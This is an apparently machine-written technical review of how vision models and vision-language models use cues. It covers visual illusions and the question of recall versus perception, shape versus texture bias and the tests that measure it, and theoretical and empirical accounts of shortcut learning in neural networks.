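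*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to test 15 models on 27 illusions. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which a model answered correctly both when asked if two things were the same and when asked if they were different. In the altered pictures, the usual answer was wrong. The last column is the fall in accuracy with inducers divided by the fall without them.

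| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, no inducers | Altered, no inducers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |

GPT-5's results are strong evidence of recall. It almost always gave the answer that fits the famous figure. Its accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5 per cent however large the change, even though it often detected the change when the inducers were absent.

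The ratio is harder to interpret for the other models. Sun and colleagues take a value near 1 to mean that perception and memory compete. But in Opus 4.1, the inducers lowered accuracy by about 21 points on both original and altered pictures, which could happen if they just made the comparison harder. The ratio also ignores direction, so Haiku 4.5's five-point rise counts the same as a five-point fall.

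GPT-5's accuracy on altered versions of size illusions rose by 64 points when it was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could detect the difference once it stopped relying on memory. But its accuracy on the original illusions fell by 84 points, so the instruction may mostly have changed its usual answer from "the same" to "different".

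### Twenty-five illusions and eight instructions

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Watanabe made new drawings of 25 illusions in three versions. The normal version contained the illusion, the reversed version had its inducers reversed, and the control version had none. Each picture came with eight kinds of instruction:

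1. A false fact that contradicts the illusion, followed by a question such as "Even so, which line looks longer?"
2. A neutral question about how the picture looks.
3. A warning not to trust appearances.
4. A question about the physical fact.
5. A statement that the figure is an illusion.
6. The kind of illusion.
7. Its name.
8. The true answer, followed by the question of how the picture looks even so.

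Each version had four drawings, each instruction had three wordings, and each combination was repeated 16 times. Each model gave 115,200 answers with thinking (reasoning before the answer) turned off and 115,200 with it on. The models gave 460,800 answers in total.

When asked about the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Haiku gave it 13 per cent of the time without thinking and 3 per cent with thinking. When asked about appearance, the models gave the illusion answer more often, and did so 71 to 89 per cent of the time even after they had received the true answer.

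Those percentages overstate the effect of the drawings, because "even so" encourages an answer other than "the same". For illusions that compare two sides, Watanabe therefore counted only answers that named a side, and calculated the share that named the one favoured by the illusion. Reversing the inducers switches the favoured side, so a model that always answers "top" scores 0.5. After being told the true answer, Sonnet and Haiku with thinking averaged 0.85 and 0.77. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, so its answers hardly depended on the inducers. The table gives scores for four illusions with thinking turned on.

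| Illusion | What people usually see | Sonnet, neutral question | Sonnet, told the truth | Haiku, neutral question | Haiku, told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | Arrow fins make equal lines look unequal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Ebbinghaus | A disc looks larger among small discs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Shepard tables | Identical tabletops look different | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
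| Ponzo | The upper of two equal bars between converging lines looks longer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The Ponzo illusion is the closest of these to the size-distance ambiguity. Converging lines suggest that the upper bar is farther away, and therefore longer. Haiku's neutral score is based on few answers, and Sonnet's answers did not follow the converging lines. Sonnet may not treat a line drawing as a scene with depth, although flat pictures can fool depth-estimation networks. The illusion may also have been too weak in these drawings, which Watanabe did not test on people. Shinozaki and colleagues dropped their own Ponzo figure after only 28.9 per cent of people saw a difference in length. The strong result for the Shepard tables, which also depend on perspective, shows that the models' answers can follow at least some illusions of depth.

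For yes-or-no questions, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusion answers on control pictures from the rate on illusions. Across both types of question, after the models had received the true answer, the drawing had a measurable effect in 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with thinking, 14 for Haiku with thinking, 13 for Sonnet without thinking and 6 for Haiku without thinking.

The models gave the illusion answer even for control versions of five figures: the Fraser spiral, the Kanizsa triangle, the Ouchi pattern, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and, for Haiku, the rotating snakes. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest the corners of an undrawn triangle. When the notches faced outwards and suggested no triangle, the models still reported one in at least 90 per cent of cases. Both models reported that the control version of the rotating snakes moved. For the actual illusions, however, Sonnet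 with thinking nearly always named the direction predicted by the pattern, so its answers there depended on more than recognising the figure.

The false statement had little influence on answers about the illusion pictures, where 81 to 87 per cent of the answers that named a side matched the illusion. On control pictures, Sonnet chose the side given in the false statement 84 per cent of the time, so the inducers seem to have outweighed a statement it would otherwise have followed. The result is less informative for Haiku without thinking, because it tended to contradict the statement even on control pictures.

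Watanabe's results are compatible with the evidence of recall in older models. A model that remembered that such figures are equal would answer the physical question correctly, because the correct answer was the same for the normal and reversed versions. The models could detect a real 10 per cent difference, but Watanabe tested this only in pictures without inducers. The study did not include illusion figures with a real difference, the combination that GPT-5 failed on.

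### Three explanations of a shared illusion

A network and a person might share an illusion because they learned from similar images, because they process images in similar ways, or because the network learned how people describe the illusion. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) discusses versions of the first two explanations. Each explanation predicts different effects when researchers change the network or the picture.

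| Explanation | A change that should alter the network's answers | A change that should matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Shared image statistics | Retraining the same design on images with different statistics | Changing the design but keeping the images |
| Similar architecture | Changing the design but keeping the images | Changing the statistics of the images |
| Memory of descriptions | Removing descriptions of illusions from the training data | Removing the inducers from a figure the network still recognises |

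MotionNet provides the clearest evidence that image statistics contribute to illusions, because reversing one statistic reversed the illusion. The network's design also contributed, because it adds a fixed offset to each unit's activity, and these offsets favour slow speeds. Lowering the contrast weakens the signal from the image but not the offsets, so the offsets have more influence. The first two explanations can therefore both be true of the same illusion.

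Illusions in networks that never learned from text cannot come from remembered descriptions, and this explanation is also unlikely when a test requires no verbal answer. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators on the Thatcher effect. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. The change likewise raised the generators' prediction errors much more when the face was upright. Across individual pictures, the increase in a model's error correlated with the loss of naturalness that people reported, at up to 0.84. For scenes with inconsistent lighting, the correlation reached only 0.64.

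Outside researchers usually cannot retrain a commercial vision-language model without descriptions of illusions, so they have to change the pictures instead. Removing the inducers can expose a model that answers from the general shape of a figure. Reversing them is a stronger test, but a model could still pass it by recalling a rule, such as which arrow fins make a line look longer. Recall also remains possible when a model keeps giving the illusion answer after being told the true one, because a model that knows how people see the figure would do the same when asked how it looks. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

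A more demanding test would vary the strength of the inducers and add real differences in length. For people, a large enough real difference cancels the illusion, and a stronger illusion needs a larger difference. A model that only recalled a rule would probably not show the same relationship. Watanabe's published drawing code lets users vary the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer fins, so researchers could adapt it for this test and show the same pictures to models and people.

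## Texture against shape, and what conflict tests measure

The best-known cue conflict in computer vision is between shape and texture in object recognition. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and its fur both indicate a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They tested four convolutional networks (CNNs) from 2012 to 2015, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

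The researchers made 1,280 pictures by combining 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. All four networks had recognised every source photograph. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. When their answer matched one of the two cues, it matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks' figures ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. The figure for ResNet-50, which later studies have used most, was 22.1 per cent.

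Texture seemed to be a shortcut. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. On these pictures, the same network's top-five accuracy was only 10 per cent, even after training on them. But a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape in 81 per cent of conflicts. It was also more accurate than the standard network under most kinds of distortion, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60 per cent, compared with the standard network's 76.

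### Answers that the score leaves out

The percentages for people and networks are values of a measure called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the picture's shape and N_texture the number that match its texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

Shape bias is the number of shape matches divided by the number of shape and texture matches combined, so it excludes answers that match neither. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reported the two kinds of match separately in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. A standard ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7 per cent of pictures and the texture in 48.4 per cent, which gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5 per cent. The other 39.9 per cent of its answers matched neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the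 Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8 per cent shape matches and 2 per cent texture matches gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent, although the first matches either cue in only 10 per cent of pictures.

The score can also rise when a network gets no better at using shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, then fitted a classifier to what it had learned. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for a network trained on labels in the usual way. But it matched shape only slightly more often, 14.2 per cent of the time instead of 13.5. Most of the difference arose because it matched texture 29.8 per cent of the time instead of 48.2, mainly giving more answers that matched neither cue.

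### How training changes the balance

Convolutional networks have no general difficulty with shape. Hermann and colleagues trained convolutional networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers therefore looked for the cause of texture bias in how developers train networks on ImageNet.

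One cause of the networks' texture bias was cropping. Developers usually train on random crops of each photograph, enlarged to a standard size, and a crop may cover as little as 8 per cent of the picture. It might show a patch of fur without the animal's outline, so shape is a less reliable cue in training than in whole photographs. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Altering the colours of the training pictures, blurring them and adding noise also raised shape bias, and combining these changes raised it further. The table gives percentages.

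| Training | Matched shape | Matched texture | Matched neither | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| With altered colours, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Also with stronger alterations and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

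Here the network did get better at using shape, since its shape matches more than tripled. It also recognised more hand-drawn sketches, but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful evidence.

Changing the network's design had much less effect. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. Networks that favoured texture also contained a lot of information about shape. A linear probe on a late layer of one ResNet-50 identified the shape's category in 66 per cent of conflict pictures, while the network's own answers matched the shape in only 16 per cent.

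More recent work confirms that training affects how much networks rely on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shift towards shape after training modelled on the development of human vision. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly followed texture in conflict pictures, but language guidance during training moved them towards shape.

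### Objections to the conflict pictures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the picture than shape did. The textures also contained colours and pieces of shape. The "bottle texture", for example, was a photograph of many bottles. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

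The objection about the background has good support. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also used filled silhouettes and found that shape played some role when a network classified artefacts, but little or none when it classified animals. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, which removed the background texture from the conflict pictures. Although the shape information stayed the same, standard networks' shape-bias scores rose about as much as they do in the usual test after training on repainted pictures.

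The icons probably mattered less. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture's category, and this group still showed a substantial shape bias. But the group saw the same icons, so the control does not rule out that the icons had an influence.

Kim and colleagues found another reason people might have chosen shape. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in pictures from the original test, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so many of the textures evidently had no clear category. An ideal observer would also choose shape in such pictures, because it is the more reliable cue. The 95.9 per cent therefore partly reflects how unclear the textures were.

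### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with one that weakens one kind of information at a time. They used 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and measured how much accuracy remained after each change. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. To suppress texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to shades of grey.

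Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a transformer trained on images paired with text.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
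|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same design kept 62 per cent without local shape, so the weakness is not inherent in the design. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, though newer, did slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50 on this test, while CLIP nearly matched people.

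Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people only had to choose the right category. When Burgert and colleagues counted each network's most probable category as its answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36 per cent of its accuracy without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75 per cent, which is close to the human figure. They also acknowledge that some newer networks may have trained on pictures with missing blocks, which could have prepared them for shuffled squares.

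The results also depended on the task. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was removed than networks trained on everyday photographs, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. Most of the networks trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

### Making the damage comparable

A larger loss of accuracy shows stronger reliance only if the two treatments do similar amounts of damage, and Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest they may not. Their filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a photograph, measured by fine local variation, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18 per cent of the shape, measured by how well the edges matched before and after. The two scales are also not comparable. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang,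 Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measure, although the object is just as easy to recognise.

Jiang and colleagues therefore measured damage by how far each treatment blurs the distinction between categories. They described every picture by a fixed set of numbers that record patterns at several scales and positions, and found the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged pictures. In the resulting space, J is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories. The Semantic Degradation Index is

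SDI = 1 − J_damaged / J_clean.

If J is 4 for clean pictures and 1 for blurred ones, the SDI is 0.75. Any other distortion that reduces J to 1 counts as equally damaging.

The researchers suppressed texture with blur and shape with a smooth warping of the picture, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

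Jiang and colleagues also changed both treatments, so matching the damage may not explain the reversed result. Four of the five networks already did worse with blur than with warping at one fixed setting of each, chosen before any matching. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72 per cent under warping. Blur also weakens edges, so some of the loss may come from damage to local shape. The SDI depends on a hand-designed description of pictures, which may not capture what matters to a network.

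It is therefore unclear whether these networks rely more on texture or on local shape. Comparing observers on a single treatment is safer, because they all see images damaged in the same way. For example, ResNet-50's improvement from 28 to 62 per cent after modern training doesn't depend on how shuffling compares with smoothing.

### Clearer cues and solid objects

Kim and colleagues criticise the usual practice in conflict tests of scoring a network on only a few categories when it has 1,000 labels. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that includes cats but not rabbits will record the answer as "cat". On the original conflict pictures, the networks they tested identified the shape 20 per cent of the time with restricted labels but only 4 per cent with all 1,000. For texture, the figures were 30 and 21 per cent.

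Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories. Half of the categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and half a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. Kim and colleagues score sensitivity to each cue separately by how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/rank.

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three pictures give a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures, so the apparent preference for texture disappeared.

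That result comes partly from the design, since the researchers chose categories to make both cues easy to recognise. They also judged the test by whether it showed the effects they expected from various training methods. The test presents each cue in as pure a form as possible, so it measures how well a network recognises shape and texture more than which one it follows when they conflict. Measuring the two sensitivities separately is still an advance, because it shows when a network recognises neither cue.

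Silhouettes leave out many of the usual cues to shape, such as the shading that shows how a surface curves. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used computer models of objects to make 120,000 pictures with substituted textures, from many viewpoints, with and without shading and shadows on the object. People recognised the shapes much better than any network did, but the gap was smaller when the pictures included shading and shadows. Tests that use only outlines may therefore exaggerate networks' texture bias.

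Shading and shadows helped people mainly when the viewpoint was unusual, and helped networks most when it was typical. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use these cues to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat them as another surface pattern. The networks may instead have seen few unusual viewpoints in training, and so learned little about how shading looks from them.

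### Preference and reliance

A conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree. A suppression test measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy a system loses when a cue is missing. Jiang and colleagues point out that a system can prefer texture and still rely more on shape.

A simple model shows how a network can rely more on shape in ordinary photographs and still classify a conflict image by its texture. Suppose a network decides between "cat" and "elephant" by adding up evidence in log-odds, as in Barua and colleagues' rule for text and images. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape contributes 3 units in favour of "cat" and texture contributes 2, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.3 per cent. Removing texture lowers the probability to 95.3 per cent, and removing shape lowers it to 88.1 per cent, so the network relies more on shape.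 Now suppose the cat has an elephant's texture, which also covers the background and so provides twice as much evidence, 4 units. The total is then 1 unit in favour of "elephant", a probability of 73 per cent. The network classifies this picture by its texture because it contains more texture evidence than the ordinary photograph did.

Preference is the better guide to failures in which a misleading cue is present, such as an animal's unusual markings or a horse photographer's copyright tag on a picture of a car. Vision-language models fail in this way when they misjudge depth because size or vertical position contradicts true distance. Reliance is the better guide when a useful cue is missing or degraded, as in fog, in a sketch or with a cheap camera. For example, MonoDepth failed to detect a fridge that had no shadow beneath it.

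A misleading cue can change a system's answer even when the system relies little on that cue. Removing texture lowers the model's score by only 4 points, because shape supplies enough evidence by itself, yet a strong misleading texture still changes the answer. A developer who tests a system only by removing suspected proxy cues could therefore miss one that duplicates the core feature in ordinary pictures but overrides it when the two disagree. Conflict tests can miss a cue that the system needs in other situations. For example, a network that always followed shape in conflicts might still need texture to recognise an object whose outline is partly hidden.

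Both measurements also apply only to the kinds and strengths of cue tested. Burgert and colleagues' results for satellite images give good reason to expect a network to do worse with a blurrier camera, but they don't show how it would label a car park painted to look like a field.

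## Which of two predictive cues a network learns

Tests on trained networks can show which cue a network uses but rarely why, because nobody controlled how well each cue predicted the label in the training photographs. Several groups have instead built training sets with cues they chose. Their results show that which cue a network learns depends on both how well each cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it.

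### Two cues that predict equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained convolutional networks on pictures of single objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In one experiment, shape and colour each identified the category perfectly, so a network could use either. Linear probes decoded colour almost perfectly from the trained networks, but decoded shape much less accurately. In some layers, they decoded shape even less accurately than in an untrained network. When shape and texture each identified the category, the probes decoded shape more accurately than texture.

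Probes on networks with random weights gave the same ranking of colour, then shape, then texture. So the cue that was easier to read before training dominated after it. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to favour texture over shape, so the ranking depends on how the training pictures display each cue and is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature and a hard one. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required the network to detect whether two digits differed. The hard feature predicted the correct label 90 per cent of the time. In some cases, training suppressed the hard feature in favour of the easy one even when the easy one was less predictive.

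### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied these two influences separately. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct training label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input, apart from how predictive it is. They built each training example in three steps:

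1. Choose a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw a value z_s for the shortcut feature and a value z_c for the core feature. Each comes from a bell curve with an SD of 1, centred on yμ_s or yμ_c. The sign of each value is that feature's best guess at the label, so a larger μ means higher predictivity.
3. Multiply each value by an amplification, α_s or α_c, and place it along its own random direction, w_s or w_c, in an input of 100 numbers. The input is x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

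A predictivity of 0.90 requires a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive, much as recording a length in centimetres instead of metres gives larger numbers but no more information. A statistically ideal classifier would rescale its weights to compensate.

That classifier would still give the shortcut some weight. In these experiments, the two features' random errors had a correlation of 0.6. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, the best weights are proportional to 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 ≈ 0.27 and 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.66, respectively. This classifier is right about 90.7 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than one that uses the core feature alone.

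The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did. They tested each classifier on an even grid of feature values, where the two features often disagree. For a classifier that treats the two labels symmetrically, their measure amounts to

reliance = 2(a_s − a_c),

where a_s is the share of test points at which the classifier's answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and a_c is the share at which it matches the sign of the core feature. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is then

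bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the amplified one. The bias remained when the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 and it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. However, a network can have a positive bias and still follow the core feature more often than the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.5 would follow the core feature slightly more often.

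The bias grew with the number of layers. It also depended on the network's activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. Linear networks, which only add and multiply by fixed weights, had little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, was enough to produce the bias. The researchers also produced a bias without amplification by passing the core feature through several random nonlinear layers that made it harder to recover.

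To test availability in pictures, they represented the shortcut as a circle and the core feature as a square, each with a colour that indicated its value. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on these pictures. When the two shapes' colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive. An object that fills more of the picture is therefore a more available cue, which may help explain why classifiers so often rely on backgrounds.

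A test with photographs of birds supports this explanation. The researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, and trained ResNet-18 to identify the type of bird. The bird indicated the label in 99 per cent of training pictures. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on these pictures.

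### Why training learns some features faster

One explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how a small training step on one example changes a network's output on another. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, set out how it determines the speed of learning:

1. For a given training set, the kernel is a table with one entry for every pair of examples.
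2. This table has eigenvectors. Each one is a pattern of outputs across the training examples that a training step strengthens or weakens without affecting the other patterns. The eigenvalue of a pattern measures how strongly training acts on it.
3. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. If training minimises squared error, the fraction of the error in pattern i that remains after time t is e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore disappear from the error first.

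Amplifying a feature raises its eigenvalue. In a linear network, the kernel for two inputs is proportional to their dot product, which in the two-feature example is

x · x′ = α_s² z_s z_s′ + α_c² z_c z_c′.

If the two features varied independently and equally, each would have its own pattern, with an eigenvalue proportional to α². Doubling the shortcut's amplification would quadruple its eigenvalue. Then, by the time training had removed 63 per cent of the error in the core feature's pattern, it would have removed 98 per cent of the error in the shortcut's pattern.

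Learning speed alone does not explain a lasting bias, because a linear network that trained for long enough would fit both patterns. This is consistent with the small bias that Hermann and colleagues found in linear networks. For ReLU networks, they instead used the kernel to calculate how the learned function would change if one feature's scale changed slightly, and took the feature with the larger effect as the one the network relied on more.

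For linear networks, they proved that the two features always have equal effects. For ReLU networks, the shortcut has the larger effect when α_s μ_s is greater than α_c μ_c. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification to reach that threshold. The formula expresses the trade-off between availability and predictivity simply, but it rests on several approximations. It applies to extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler curve. It also assumes that examples with the same label vary very little, whereas a feature that is wrong 15 per cent of the time must vary a lot among them. The two features' effects differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

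Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can also have a large eigenvalue because it is common. They consider training examples that fall into clusters, such as many water birds on water and a few on land. Suppose 95 per cent of examples belong to a cluster with the shortcut and 5 per cent to a cluster without it. Suppose also that the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions, each at a distance of 1 from the origin, and that examples scatter around each centre with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. For a linear network, the eigenvalues are then 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so it learns the common cluster's direction seven times as fast as the rare cluster's.

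In this case the imbalance remains after training. The final weight on each direction is its cluster's share of the examples divided by its eigenvalue, which gives 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.90 for the common cluster and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 for the rare one. At the centre of the rare cluster, the network's output is therefore a third of its target. If the variance were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the weights would be almost equal, at about 0.999 and 0.98. The unequal weights give the smallest squared error that a linear function can achieve on the training distribution, whereas amplification moves the network away from that optimum. They fit rare examples poorly because those examples contribute little to the average error.

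Lim and colleagues proved these results only for linear networks, but they found similar patterns in nonlinear ones. In a small convolutional ReLU network trained on the bird pictures, the components with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background. In ResNet-18, shortcut labels were less predictive than the true labels but more closely aligned with the kernel's top eigenvectors.

### A proof for a rule that is harder to learn

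The kernel account assumes that a network's features are fixed, but real networks also learn new features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed feature learning from start to finish in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d digits, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two digits differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third digit matches the label except in a small fraction λ of examples, and the remaining digits are random. The XOR rule is always right, so it is more predictive than the third digit.

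XOR is hard to learn because neither of its digits reveals anything about the label by itself. The third digit does, so the network can reduce its error immediately by putting more weight on it. The proof describes what happens next:

1. Within a very short time, the signs of the weights line up so that every hidden unit's response to the third digit pushes the output in the right direction.
2. The weights on the third digit then grow exponentially. The XOR feature can also grow, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 for an input of 10,000 digits.
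3. Once the third digit gives confident, correct answers for most examples, those examples produce almost no error and so hardly change the network. The exceptions still produce large errors but are too rare to have much effect, so the XOR feature stays small.

The researchers proved that this happens even when there are enough training examples that the network would have learned XOR had the third digit been random. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on those that contradict it.

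The main limitation is that the proof requires exceptions to become ever rarer as d grows. If their share stays fixed, the exceptions can eventually stop the shortcut from growing and let the network learn XOR. For a simplified model of one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the time at which the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut:

time = log(√γ / s) / [2λ(1 − λ)γ], where γ = log[(1 − λ)/λ]

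and s is the initial strength of the XOR feature. If s is 0.01, the time is about 13 units when 10 per cent of examples are exceptions, 59 units when 1 per cent are, and 404 units when 0.1 per cent are. The result suggests that a network with few exceptions in its training data may need to train for much longer before it learns the better rule.

This formula does not reliably predict what full networks learn. In one simulated network with 10 per cent exceptions, the XOR feature remained heavily suppressed. With more exceptions, some hidden units learned XOR, the correct rule, after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

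*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar sequence in a network trained on pictures of coloured digits, where colour predicted the label but the digit determined it. The network learned colour quickly and the digit later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased its bias towards the shortcut, colour, and using fewer examples in each training step reduced it. The paper's theory also links training on the whole dataset at each step to learning shortcuts, and training on small random batches to learning core features. But the theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so it cannot explain how those parts form.

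### A single pixel and the effect of training order

Large objects are more available to a network than small ones, but even a tiny cue can be available if it is consistent. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) took photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as aeroplane and horse, and enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels. They then changed one pixel in each photograph, and its approximate location and colour depended on the category. Two kinds of convolutional network learned to classify the photographs almost perfectly. When the researchers gave each photograph a pixel from another category, the networks' accuracy fell to chance or below. When they removed the pixel, one network's accuracy was near chance and the other's was somewhat higher.

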